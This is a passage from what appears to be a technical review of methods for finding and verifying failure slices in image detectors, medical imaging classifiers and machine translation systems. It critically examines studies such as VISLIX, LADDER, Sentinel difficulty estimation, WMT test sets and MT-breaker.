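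One car slice contained mainly airport scenes. According to the automatic explanation, the detector had mistaken trucks and airplanes for cars. The experts broadly agreed, but one also noticed images in which "the model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." Another found mislabelled trucks in a slice about buses. A third searched for couches among the chair detector's errors and concluded that inconsistent labelling could explain many of the false alarms. Yan and colleagues don't report how many labelling errors the experts found. In *Self-Supervised Radiograph Anatomical Region Classification* (2024), a radiologist re-read all 328 apparent errors of an X-ray classifier and found that 116 of the images had the wrong label.

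If annotators regularly leave cars at airports unlabelled, new airport images labelled by the same annotators won't reveal the mistake, but a professional who looks at the images will.

The automatic explanations were sometimes wrong as well. For one dog slice, VISLIX's explanation was that the detector mistook towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it's more likely that towels or pillows hid part of the dog, or that the detector outlined only part of it. Most explanations of individual errors in that slice were sound, so the mistake probably arose when a language model summarized them. A team that relied on the summary and collected photographs of towels without dogs would have been testing the wrong explanation.

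VISLIX also lets users test their own ideas. To check whether snow affected the car detector, one expert searched for cars in snow and adjusted the cutoff until the results contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The program calculated that the detector found 27 percent of the cars in this group, compared with 78 percent in the whole validation set. The expert concluded that snow cover, branches and low visibility can worsen the detector's performance.

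The comparison is biased against the detector, though. The search covers only written explanations of errors, so it cannot find correct detections. VISLIX then adds correct detections that closely resemble the selected errors, but the reported rates imply that it added only three. Cars in snow that the detector found easily may therefore be missing from the count. A fair test would first collect cars in snow and then count how many the detector missed.

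There is better evidence that some slices reflected real weaknesses. The researchers took eight slices that experts had saved for the person detector, found similar training images, and trained the detector on those images for one more round. Its overall score, mean average precision, rose from 75.4 to between 78 and 79 percent, while another round on the original training data lowered it to 72.7. But they measured these scores on the same validation images the slices came from, and left testing on other images to future work.

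### Clinicians and discovered slices

No published study appears to have had clinicians read new cases from an automatically discovered slice. The closest medical studies start from a pattern a clinician noticed, test discovered slices against existing labels, or have clinicians re-read the original errors.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found the best-known pattern. While reviewing a chest X-ray model's errors, the radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then recorded whether the X-ray showed a drain for every collapsed lung in the test set, including those the model had got right, so the comparison did not rest on a selection of errors. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random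 diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The second group matters more clinically because those patients have not yet had treatment.

The researchers then checked whether simple clustering could find the same group. Among the collapsed-lung cases, 17 percent of those in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the groups that a radiologist had identified. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29 percent of one cluster and 26 percent of the other.

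*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found the drain pattern automatically in the same public collection of X-rays. The method compares the model's internal features for correct and incorrect cases, retrieves sentences from radiology reports that match the difference, and has a language model propose explanations. The classifier they tested recognized about 98 percent of collapsed lungs with drains and 31 percent of those without. Ghosh and colleagues say that clinicians validate the proposed explanations before anyone tries to correct the model, but the main text gives no results of that review, including how many explanations the clinicians rejected. X-rays from another hospital would be a stronger test than a second analysis of the same collection.

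Some medical slices may not be describable. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) cluster X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, without using the model's errors. They merge clusters of fewer than 10 images into a group of outliers. In one dataset, the model's AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.645 on the outliers and 0.835 overall. Differences in age, sex or viewing angle did not produce a comparable drop. Performance on the outliers was worse than average in seven of nine combinations of disease and dataset, and better in the other two.

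Halimi and colleagues found no obvious visual or demographic explanation for these outliers, and a radiologist might see nothing that they share. But a test on new cases would not need a written description of the group, because a program could assign new X-rays to it by the same calculation. Radiologists could then re-read those X-rays to separate the model's errors from wrong labels. Halimi and colleagues relied on the existing labels, as did Liu and colleagues in their tests on planted X-ray failures.

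*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a blinded clinical test. The researchers trained five neural networks to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. They selected 190 images that all five misdiagnosed and 80 that all five diagnosed correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed the images in random order without seeing the labels.

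The dermatologists' agreement with the labels had a kappa of 0.61 on images that the networks got right and 0.08, barely above chance, on images that the networks got wrong. The dermatologists also agreed less with each other on the images that the networks got wrong (0.275, compared with 0.456). Wrong labels alone should not lower the dermatologists' agreement with each other, so many of these images were probably hard to diagnose from a photograph.

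The study has blinding, professional evaluators and a comparison group, but it doesn't test whether a slice predicts new errors. The 190 images are the original errors, with no stated property in common, and the comparison images are easier than average because all five networks had succeeded on them. Blurred images are one possible slice. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise poor, and Cino and colleagues used automatic blur detection to look for more in the dataset. To test this slice, another team could collect new blurred and sharp photographs and compare the networks' error rates on them. The team would need biopsy results for both groups because dermatologists could not reliably diagnose the blurred photographs by sight alone.

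## Professional ratings of existing texts selected as hard to translate

In machine translation, researchers can test predictions of failure without commissioning new expert judgments. Each year WMT has people score translations of the same texts by a dozen or more systems, and it publishes the scores. A researcher can pick the texts that look hard and then look up their translations' scores. The selection could not have influenced the raters, because they had already finished.

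Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, ran this test on ratings from 2024. They use the term "difficulty estimation" for predicting a translation's quality from the source text alone. A reliable estimator would help a team like the one at Apple decide which sentences to send to professional translators.

### Measuring a prediction of difficulty

Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty as the quality score its translation receives, so a low score means a hard text. Each score applies to one system and one target language. If a rater gives a system's Czech translations of two passages 60 and 90 points, the first passage is harder for that system to translate into Czech. It may be no harder for a different system, or for the same system translating into Japanese.

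To grade an estimator, the researchers compare two rankings of the source texts, one by predicted difficulty and one by the human scores for a single system's translations into a single language. Kendall's tau-b measures how far the rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

Here C is the number of pairs of texts in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied in only one of the rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The final figure is the average over all systems and languages.

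Their best estimator, Sentinel-src-24, is a neural network that predicts the score from the source text. Some of the same researchers had built the original Sentinel-src to learn which texts tend to get high or low ratings regardless of the translation, because automatic metrics might exploit such patterns. The 2024 version was trained on WMT ratings up to 2023, so its training data included neither the test texts nor their ratings. The main test used ESA scores for translations of 634 English texts into eight languages and 1,954 Czech texts into Ukrainian, with 11 to 16 translations of each text per language.

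| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Text's average human score over all systems and languages | 0.224 | 61% |
| XCOMET metric, applied to the translations that people rated | 0.221 | 61% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 59% |
| XCOMET, applied to translations by four other systems | 0.177 | 59% |
| Text length | 0.121 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.077–0.080 | 54% |
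| Random numbers | 0.003 | 50% |

The first row is roughly the highest value that any source-only predictor could reach, and calculating it requires the human scores. It is low because the rest of the variation depends on the particular system, the target language and the rater. Sentinel reaches about four fifths of that value. XCOMET does only slightly better even though it uses the actual translations, which is a poor result for a metric designed to evaluate them.

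GPT-4o was worse than a word count at identifying texts that are hard to translate. The researchers had asked it what language proficiency a person would need to translate each text, but people seem to struggle with different texts than translation systems do. Scores from any two of the four systems correlated at 0.15 to 0.22, while the systems' correlations with a human translator's scores were only 0.11 to 0.14. Average word rarity was no use either (−0.040), so text length is probably a better simple baseline for a discovery tool.

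The weak agreement between systems also limits what a general estimator like Sentinel can find, because Sentinel makes the same prediction for every system. Some of the disagreement is noise in the ratings, but some must come from weaknesses that only some systems have. A slice discovery method that works from a single system's errors could in principle find those weaknesses.

### How a weak predictor finds a harder quarter

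An estimator that puts 59 percent of pairs in the right order is nearly useless for predicting whether a particular text will be translated badly. It can still select a harder group of texts, because much of the error in individual predictions averages out over many texts.

If predictions and scores both follow bell curves, a Kendall correlation of 0.182 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.28. The quarter of texts with the highest predicted difficulty would then average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean prediction, so their scores should average 0.28 × 1.27, or 0.36, standard deviations below the mean score. If the standard deviation of the scores is 15 points, that is about 5 points.

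The actual drop was 5.3 points. Proietti and colleagues kept the quarter of the texts that each method ranked as hardest and looked up the human scores:

| Method of choosing the quarter | Average score | Perfect translations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.4 | 21.0% |
| Command A, a language model | 83.0 | 16.1% |
| Text length | 82.7 | 14.1% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 79.1 | 12.1% |
| XCOMET on other systems' translations | 78.3 | 13.3% |
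| Text's average human score | 74.9 | 13.3% |

If any score below perfect counts as an error, the hit rate is 88 percent in the quarter of texts Sentinel selected and 79 percent in a random quarter. The gap between Sentinel's quarter and the other three quarters is larger, about 11 or 12 points, because a random quarter includes some of the hard texts. The corresponding gap in average score is about 7 points.

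This definition of an error is so lenient that most translations meet it, wherever they come from. The average score is more informative, and selecting texts with Sentinel lowered it a little over half as much as selecting them by the human scores themselves would have. The 74.9 in the last row is slightly too low because the same scores were used both to select the texts and to measure the result, much as a discovery tool's error rates are. For English texts this bias should be small, since each average draws on about 100 scores.

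### How much of the difficulty is length

Sentinel's difficulty predictions depend heavily on text length. Their correlation with length is 0.66, compared with only 0.22 for difficulty measured by the average human score. Proietti and colleagues acknowledge that all their estimators are biased toward longer texts.

Longer passages offer more chances for error, so a team could have professionals confirm many errors in a selection of long passages without learning what is hard for the system to translate.

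Length explains only part of Sentinel's correlation. A rough correction that holds length constant lowers it from 0.182 to about 0.14. The results by type of text are less reassuring. The researchers selected the hardest quarter separately within each domain, so the drop in scores can't come from favoring a difficult domain. The table shows average ESA scores.

| Domain | Random quarter | Longest quarter | Sentinel's quarter |
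|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86.5 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Social media | 84.7 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| Literary | 84.7 | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| Speech | 80.3 | 82.0 | 77.5 |

For news and fiction, counting words works about as well as the neural network, Sentinel. Sentinel's advantage comes from social media and speech, and in speech the longest passages were easier than average.

Sentinel and text length are closer still when compared on MQM ratings, which were available for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. The correlation was 0.246 for Sentinel and 0.222 for length. MQM adds up penalties over the whole passage, so length has a built-in advantage. The average penalty was 2.5 points in a random quarter of the texts, 4.5 in the longest quarter and 5.1 in the quarter Sentinel selected. In news and fiction, the longest quarter had a higher penalty than Sentinel's.

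The most direct check would compare texts of equal length. Proietti and colleagues did something similar by hand with the later Sentinel-src-25, which was also trained on the 2024 ratings. They read 200 texts, sorted into ten groups by length, half of them predicted to be easy and half difficult. The difficult ones often had complicated constructions, reported speech or missing words, as in headlines. "City get a nice easy draw at home" was among the English texts predicted to be hardest, although it has only eight words. A reader has to know that City is a football club and that "draw" here means the selection of an opponent. "Developing the next generation of hybrid vehicles in Europe" is slightly longer but was among those predicted to be easiest. The researchers thought that the predictions generally matched human perception, but they did not report human scores for the 200 texts by length.

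### Hard texts without a named slice

The 2024 test has new examples, a comparison group and raters who could not have known which texts an estimator would later choose, but it has no failure slice. Sentinel gives each text a score, and the texts with the worst scores, like MT-breaker's sentences, need not have anything else in common.

A team could treat the texts that Sentinel puts in the hardest quarter as a group, since a program can apply that rule to new texts. This would be enough to decide which translations a professional should check. But if 40 of the team's 200 lease clauses were in the hardest quarter, the team would still not know whether to buy legal training data, shorten the clauses or rewrite them in plainer English.

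The properties that the researchers noticed in the difficult texts, such as "headlines with missing words", are candidates for real slices. To test this one, a team could have professionals compare translations of new headlines with translations of complete sentences of the same length and topic. Sentinel's ranking alone doesn't predict the result, because headlines may be common in the hardest group for reasons other than their missing words.

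Sentinel learned to predict ratings from the same annual evaluations that supplied the test ratings. If raters habitually mark down certain kinds of text, such as rambling speech, Sentinel can learn to predict those lower ratings and do well on the test whether or not the translations contain more serious errors. Ratings from a second group of professionals with different instructions would be a better check for such errors.

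### The WMT25 test set

In 2025 WMT began using difficulty estimation to build its test set (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organizers scored each paragraph with Sentinel-src-25, averaged the scores for each document, and kept the most difficult documents. They then read the selected texts and removed any that were garbled.

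The selection was strictest for speech. The organizers collected about 2,700 videos in each source language and took a 30- to 50-second excerpt from each. They discarded 90 percent of the excerpts after difficulty sampling, then about two thirds of the rest by hand, which left 59 to 86 per language. They also sampled news and social media by difficulty, but had too few texts to do this in the other domains. The English literary material, for example, was two chapters of one amateur story.

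Raters then scored the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. For most languages, they used ESA, with two ratings per segment. The paper calls the raters professional annotators, but their backgrounds varied. Professional translators rated Estonian, while linguists, researchers and students rated translations from and into Czech, and a paid crowd of high-performing bilingual workers rated several languages, including Russian and Ukrainian. Agreement between raters of the same language ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, so individual scores are very noisy for some languages.

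In 2024, the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100. In 2025, the best system often scored below 90, although for most segments at least one system reached 90. WMT also changed the languages, systems and raters between the two years, so difficulty sampling is only one possible reason for the lower scores.

The literary texts serve as a rough comparison because they did not go through difficulty sampling. The figures below are the best system's scores, averaged over translations from English into 11 languages. They leave out Maasai, for which even the best translations were mostly unusable.

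| Domain | Sampled by difficulty | Average score of the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Literary | No | 94.5 |
| Social media | Yes | 89.0 |
| News | Yes | 87.5 |
| Speech | Yes | 82.8 |

Literary texts scored about 2 points below news in the 2024 data but 7 points above it in 2025, as one would expect if sampling made the news harder. Length can't explain the change, because the literary segments were longer, averaging 117 words against 95 for news.

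But the literary texts also differed from the previous year's, and the organizers had restricted English news to opinion pieces because these tend to be more complex. The 2024 figures average all systems, not just the best. Kocmi and colleagues add that error marking may overrate translations of fiction, since a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. Speech already had the lowest scores in 2024, before any difficulty sampling, and the organizers attribute its difficulty mainly to mistakes in the automatic transcripts.

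The obvious comparison group would be a random sample of the documents that Sentinel rejected, but the systems never translated them, so the 2025 ratings can't be used to measure how much harder the selected ones were. A few dozen randomly chosen speech excerpts, mixed in with the selected ones, would have given a direct estimate for that domain at modest cost.

### One system on the 2024 and 2026 test sets

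*North Small Translate*, a September 2026 report from the AI company Cohere (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), includes errors that people marked in one system's translations of the WMT24 and WMT26 test sets. Because the system was the same, differences between systems can't explain a difference in results between the two test sets. The report counts the segments with at least one major error, which is close to the definition of a hit recommended earlier.

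Averaged over nine target languages, the share rose from 15.8 percent on the 2024 texts to 24.0 percent on the 2026 texts. It rose from 22.9 to 37.1 percent for German and from 14.2 to 34.9 percent for Mexican Spanish. It hardly changed for Italian, from 11.9 to 11.5 percent, and fell from 29.9 to 19.3 percent for Korean. Because there are only nine languages and they vary so much, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average rise is wide, from about 1 to 16 percentage points.

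Kocmi and colleagues advise some caution because the two evaluations took place in different months, with somewhat different annotators and alongside different systems. The labels on the scoring slider had also changed, though they argue that this would barely affect the marking of major errors. That is plausible, because when Zouhar and Kocmi had ten bilingual speakers rate translations in two entirely different interfaces, the average number of errors for a middling system was 3.8 in one and 3.4 in the other, a difference within the margin of error. The change of annotators is more worrying, since the number of marked errors can depend heavily on who marks them. The report also discloses that its lead author helps to organize WMT.

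A bigger difficulty is working out why the newer texts produced more errors. WMT (2026) announced that its new test set would come with instructions, such as a glossary or level of formality to follow, and that ignoring them would count as a translation error. It also planned to include documents in formats such as HTML, which a system must translate without breaking the code. These changes could raise the error rate even if the sentences were no harder to translate. But software was the easiest domain in the 2026 set, so not every new kind of material made the test harder.

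Segment length could also account for the rise, since the comparison does not adjust for it. If a system makes major errors at a constant rate per word and 15.8 percent of segments contain at least one, then segments about 60 percent longer would raise that share to 24 percent. The Cohere team could test this by reporting major errors per 100 words for each test set, or by comparing only segments of similar length.

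Error categories would help separate the other explanations. A rise in ignored glossary terms would suggest the new instructions were the cause, while a rise in ordinary mistranslations would suggest the texts were harder. *In the Blind* notes that the official WMT26 ratings have no error categories.

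## Professional ratings of texts found by search or written to cause translation errors

An existing test set contains a limited number of hard texts. MT-breaker avoids this limit by writing new texts, and the topic search of Xu and colleagues does so by sampling the web. Both use automatic scores of the tested systems' translations to choose texts, so those scores are poor evidence that the texts are hard. MT-breaker appears to be the only such method whose texts professionals have rated.

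### How MT-breaker picks a text

MT-breaker starts from an ordinary text and works in four steps:

1. The target system translates the current version of the text.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads all the versions so far with their translations and writes a new version meant to be harder to translate.
3. The program repeats the first two steps, usually ten times.
4. Two automatic judges, MetricX and a prompted language model, score every version, and the program keeps the one with the lowest average score.

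The last step keeps the version with the lowest of eleven scores, so it favors versions that the judge happened to mark harshly. In one Czech run that Zouhar and colleagues published, the sixth and eighth rounds produced the same English sentence and the same translation, but the language-model judge gave the translation 70 points the first time and 62 the second. Part of the selected text's apparent difficulty is therefore scoring noise, and its score would tend to rise if it were judged again.

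The researchers compared these rewritten texts with two other kinds. In one variant of MT-breaker, the model writes the first text itself and then revises it in the same way. In a simpler baseline, the model writes difficult texts from scratch without seeing any translations, and the program keeps the worst-scoring one in every ten.

### What the professionals found

For the human check, the researchers used 100 texts aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash in each of Czech and German. Translators from a professional language company marked the errors in MQM categories and gave each translation a score from 0 to 100, as in ESA. The table shows how far the average score of Gemini's translations fell below the average for ordinary WMT texts. To put MQM on a similar scale, the researchers multiplied the penalty points by four and subtracted the result from 100.

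| Score | Given by | Rewritten texts | Invented and revised texts | Texts from the simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Automatic judge | 17.8 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| MetricX | Automatic judge | 9.8 | 30.5 | 15.3 |
| MQM | Professionals | 7.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| ESA | Professionals | 2.7 | 13.1 | 3.1 |

The professionals' scores fell for all three kinds of text, but by less than the automatic scores did. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but a somewhat smaller drop is expected because the automatic scores were used to select the texts. The ESA drop for the rewritten texts could be due to chance. If scores vary by about 20 points from text to text, the drop's 95 percent confidence interval is roughly −1 to 7 points.

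The MQM result is stronger. A drop of 7.0 corresponds to 1.7 penalty points per text, or about a third of a major error. Rewriting made texts about a fifth longer on average, but the extra length would add only 0.3 penalty points if the rate of errors per word stayed constant. Mistranslations made up 18.5 percent of the marked errors in ordinary texts and 28 to 33 percent in the generated ones, so the additional errors were not only stylistic.

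However, rewriting lowered one human score, MQM, more in Czech (11.6 points versus 2.4 in German) and the other, ESA, more in German (4.3 points versus 1.0 in Czech). Without confidence intervals for either score, it is hard to say which language was affected more.

The simple baseline did about as well as rewriting on ESA and somewhat worse on MQM. So ten rounds of feedback produced texts little harder than those obtained by asking a language model for hard texts and keeping the hardest. Rewriting did preserve the character of the original texts. A language model rated the naturalness of the rewritten texts at 83 out of 100, against 93 for ordinary texts, 54 for the baseline and 30 for the invented and revised texts.

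None of these figures is a hit rate, because the professionals rated the same texts that the program had selected, and Zouhar and colleagues report average scores instead of the share of texts with a major error. The study confirms that the search found text that Gemini translates worse. It doesn't show whether another sentence of the same kind would also fail, because MT-breaker doesn't identify what kind of sentence it has found.

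### Texts that translators left untranslated

Zouhar and colleagues also asked professional translators to translate the English texts. The translators left untranslated 0.5 percent of the ordinary texts, 1.5 percent of the rewritten ones, 4 percent of those from the simple baseline and 28.5 percent of the invented and revised ones.

That last average combines 53 percent for translation into German with only 4 percent for Czech. The model wrote separate texts for each language, so the German set may really have been worse. But a gap that wide probably also reflects how readily the two groups of translators gave up. The human scores for each kind of text cover only the segments that people translated, which is less than half of those in the invented German texts.

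Some examples help explain the translators' reluctance. One text from the baseline begins "The grizzled grackle, having grabbled a grub, gargled a guttural greeting." A translator could hardly keep both the meaning and the alliteration. Rewriting sometimes produced similarly difficult text, as when it turned a camper's remarks about instant grits into heavy surfer slang that includes "It's bussin'."

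Inputs like these would distort a test of a failure slice. If a fifth of the slice has no good translation, evaluators will confirm errors there whatever system the team uses, and the lift will look like a weakness of the system. A team can guard against this by having translators flag untranslatable sources before they see any machine output, and by reporting the lift with and without the flagged items.

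### Difficulty for people and for machines

Comparing Gemini's translations with the professional ones also helps show whether the texts are hard for Gemini in particular or hard to translate in general. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the two sets of translations differ very little, which is a fair reading of the ESA scores but not of the MQM scores.

| Texts | Gemini, ESA | Translators, ESA | Gemini, MQM | Translators, MQM |
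|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0 | 69.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| Rewritten | 65.3 | 67.2 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Invented and revised | 54.9 | 54.5 | 81.1 | 89.2 |

Gemini's MQM score was 12.7 points lower on the invented texts than on ordinary ones, while the translators' score was 3.6 points lower. Nearly all of that difference comes from Czech, where Gemini fell from 90.0 to 72.4 while the translators rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.0. In German, both lost about 8 points. The rewritten texts are less informative because neither Gemini's ESA score nor the translators' changed by more than 3 points.

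The similar ESA scores are compatible with the weak correlation (0.11 to 0.14) that Proietti and colleagues found between difficulty for a human translator and difficulty for translation systems. Proietti and colleagues compared how individual texts ranked. Most of those texts were ordinary, and a low score often depended on one slip or one strict rater. Zouhar and colleagues compared averages over groups of texts deliberately made difficult using a model. Obscure words and puns can lower the average score for both people and machines without putting the texts in the same order for both.

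The way language models generate hard text may also contribute. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that their model imitates online discussions of translation, which are mostly about what people find difficult. That would fit the study by Proietti and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's predictions were poor and were also based on what people find difficult.

Comparing the system with professional translators helps a team decide what to do about a failure slice. If professionals make just as many errors on the same sentences, the source text may be ambiguous or badly written, and more training data probably won't help much. If professionals translate the sentences easily and the system doesn't, the team has found something it could fix. Judging by the MQM ratings, the system's errors on the invented Czech texts look fixable, while the invented German texts seem to be just as hard for professionals.

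### Topic search as a bandit problem

Xu and colleagues treat their search for hard topics as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide a fixed number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. Here each topic is a machine, and the payout is the difficulty of a passage drawn from it. Each play consists of finding a passage on the web, translating it and scoring the translations.

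The rule that worked best was epsilon-greedy. At each draw, a new topic is chosen with a fixed probability, 0.7 in the main comparisons, and at most 25 passages are taken from any one topic. A search of 20,000 draws costs an estimated $104.

The five hardest topics were all legal:

| Topic | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Prison vs. jail | 39.5 |
| Leasehold estates | 29.6 |
| Future interests | 29.5 |
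| Removal from state to federal court | 21.2 |
| Victim impact statements | 21.0 |

Length doesn't explain these scores. The passages averaged 29 to 34 words, while the much easier WMT24 news passages averaged 54. Nor do the topics seem peculiar to one system. The ten hardest topics for Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked on average 10th for Google Translate and 31st for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, out of roughly 3,000. (Identical lists would give an average of 5.5.)

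This method comes closer than MT-breaker to producing a failure slice, because each topic has a name and anyone can look for more passages about it. But the evidence that a topic stays hard on new passages is weaker than it appears. Xu and colleagues describe their check of the estimated difficulties as independent, yet after 6,000 draws the estimated and actual averages for the chosen topics were both 23.98. Two separate samples would rarely agree to the second decimal. By then the search had probably drawn all 25 passages available for each chosen topic, so both averages came from the same passages.

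Xu and colleagues collected no human ratings. They explain individual mistakes, but a language model produced the breakdown of errors by type and severity. They therefore rely on agreement between automatic metrics to show that the topics are really difficult.

### Over-optimizing a metric

To test that agreement, the researchers repeated the search using different metrics to guide it. GEMBA, which guided their main search, is a prompted Gemini model, and MetricX is a network trained to predict human ratings. The table shows how difficult the chosen topics were according to each metric after 2,000 and 20,000 draws.

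| Search guided by | Difficulty on MetricX | Difficulty on GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 17.3 → 20.1 | 6.5 → 5.7 |
| GEMBA | 11.9 → 12.7 | 16.6 → 23.6 |
| Average of both | 14.1 → 15.3 | 12.2 → 18.0 |

The first row is the case mentioned earlier, in which the search increasingly selected passages that got bad scores only from MetricX. How bad this was depends on the starting score, which the paper reports inconsistently. According to the table's caption, GEMBA difficulty was 8.0 before the search, so the search would have ended with topics with lower GEMBA difficulty than those it started with. The main text instead gives 8.0 as the starting score on MetricX.

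Guiding the search by GEMBA worked better, since difficulty rose on both metrics. But between 4,000 and 20,000 draws, difficulty rose by 2.8 points on GEMBA and only 0.3 on MetricX, so most of the late improvement may be specific to GEMBA as well. Xu and colleagues suggest either averaging two dissimilar metrics or stopping when a metric outside the search stops rising. Both are sensible and require no extra sampling, though a metric used to decide when to stop is no longer fully independent evidence.

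The same problem appears when researchers train a model to write hard texts. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model for rewriting English texts in ways that lowered an automatic score. One version was trained against Sentinel, which predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and learned to join short sentences into very long ones. Sentinel's score fell, but COMET, a metric that evaluates the actual translations, scored translations of the rewritten texts slightly higher than those of the originals (0.66 against 0.63).

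Versions of the model trained against COMET did lower the translations' COMET scores, but training had to stop before the rewrites became meaningless. At step 2,000, a rewrite of a sentence about Guinness was still readable: "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked." By step 3,000, the model wrote only "high-five" over and over, and the COMET scores were the lowest yet, so a team choosing a test set by score alone would have picked this repetitive text.

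### When two metrics agree and people don't

When two metrics agree, the result isn't a quirk of one of them, but both could be making the same mistake. One experiment suggests that shared mistakes are common on unusual text. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) swapped words in ordinary sentences to lower Sentinel's prediction, while other models scored the grammar and fluency. A sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

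Thirteen people from the researchers' academic network, not professional evaluators, rated translations of 25 texts in several versions. The translations came from NLLB, an older open system, and covered five languages. The first two columns below show NLLB's average scores across those languages on a larger set of 200 texts. Higher is better for xCOMET, while MetricX here scores errors from 0 to 25, so lower is better.

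| Version of the text | xCOMET | MetricX errors | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| A language model replaced two words | 0.77 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Guided word swaps, then a fluency repair | 0.77 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

NLLB's scores on both metrics fell sharply after a language model replaced two words to make the text harder, but its human ratings did not fall. After the guided swaps, the human ratings fell by 0.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that just reaches zero. The human study included so few texts that a modest decline after the language model's replacements could also have gone undetected. On the metrics alone, the two methods would have looked almost equally successful.

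Metric scores can also be misleading when the source text is nonsense. When Kalikman and colleagues replaced two words at random with common English words, the average xCOMET score over three systems fell from 0.93 to about 0.75, lower than the 0.82 from their own method. Their guided swaps also made the English worse. Human ratings of its grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 5, and ratings of how likely it was to appear online fell from 4.4 to 2.8. A low score on such a text could mean that the system failed or that nobody could have translated it much better.

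### A blinded comparison of rewritten texts

Zogaj and colleagues ran a better-controlled human study of their trained rewriter. Ten native German speakers with advanced English, again not described as professionals, each rated 30 of 50 WMT25 texts on scales from 1 to 100. They saw three versions of each text side by side in random order: the original, a rewrite by the untrained model and a rewrite by the trained one. NLLB had translated each version into German.

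| Version | Translation quality | Naturalness of the English | Grammar of the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| Untrained model's rewrite | 57.6 | 64.4 | 74.8 |
| Trained model's rewrite | 41.3 | 60.0 | 67.1 |

Comparing the trained model's rewrites with the untrained ones separates the effect of training from the effect of machine rewriting in general. Translation quality was 16 points lower for the trained model's rewrites, a much clearer difference in human ratings than MT-breaker's. The training signal came only from translations into Italian, so the difficulty also carried over to a language not used in the search.

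However, the 50 texts came from the model's training set, and NLLB had supplied part of the training signal. NLLB's translations of the original texts scored only 56.5, so the result may not extend to stronger systems. Loss of fluency probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the less natural of the trained model's rewrites weren't consistently translated worse.

The trained model also provides a clue that MT-breaker doesn't. At the checkpoint the researchers selected, it had begun to overuse certain colloquial phrases, including "low key", "real deal" and "dead set". Zogaj and colleagues note that overused phrases may point to real weaknesses but don't pursue the idea. A team could test the slice "sentences with colloquial fixed phrases" by collecting such sentences from ordinary writing, along with plainer sentences of the same length, and having professionals judge both.

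### Hard examples written by people

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) object that test sets built by automatic search or generation are often unnatural and don't reflect what people translate. The criticism has some credibility because their lead author helped develop both MT-breaker and the topic search. It applies less to the topic search, whose passages come from web pages. Their alternative, the Last Translation Benchmark, consists of 3,456 examples that people wrote or chose.

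A contributor submits an input, a correct translation and one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy. The submission qualifies only if at least eight of ten systems break a rule and the contributor's own translation satisfies every rule. A second person who knows both languages then checks that an expert translator could produce a good translation from the same input. One accepted input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although the sentence makes clear that they are men.

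The project then had 22 people fluent in the relevant languages re-rate translations of 317 examples. They scored the contributors' translations at 81.4 on average, those of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.0 and those of Google Translate at 39.4. After reading the rules, they scored the contributors' translations at 90.8 and Gemini's at 68.1. Some of these failures are evidently easy to miss until someone points them out, or matter less to other readers than to the person who wrote the rule.

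Automatic judges did much worse when they graded translations without the rules. On the benchmark's main evaluation set, all six language models used this way rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones. Their rankings of translators had an average correlation of 0.35 with the annotators' rankings, compared with 0.91 for language models that checked the specific rules. A judge that fails to detect that the nurses are men will accept the translation system's mistake. A search guided by such a judge would miss this kind of failure, and a second judge of the same sort wouldn't reveal the omission.

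The benchmark can't supply a hit rate either, because it includes only inputs that most systems fail on. Contributors made about ten attempts for each valid submission, and calculating an error rate would require the unsuccessful attempts too. To find out whether systems generally mishandle gender when only the context reveals it, a team would have to write or collect such sentences without first testing them on a system, keep the ones that are translated perfectly, and have professionals rate all the translations.

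## Human checks of failures reported by automatic judges

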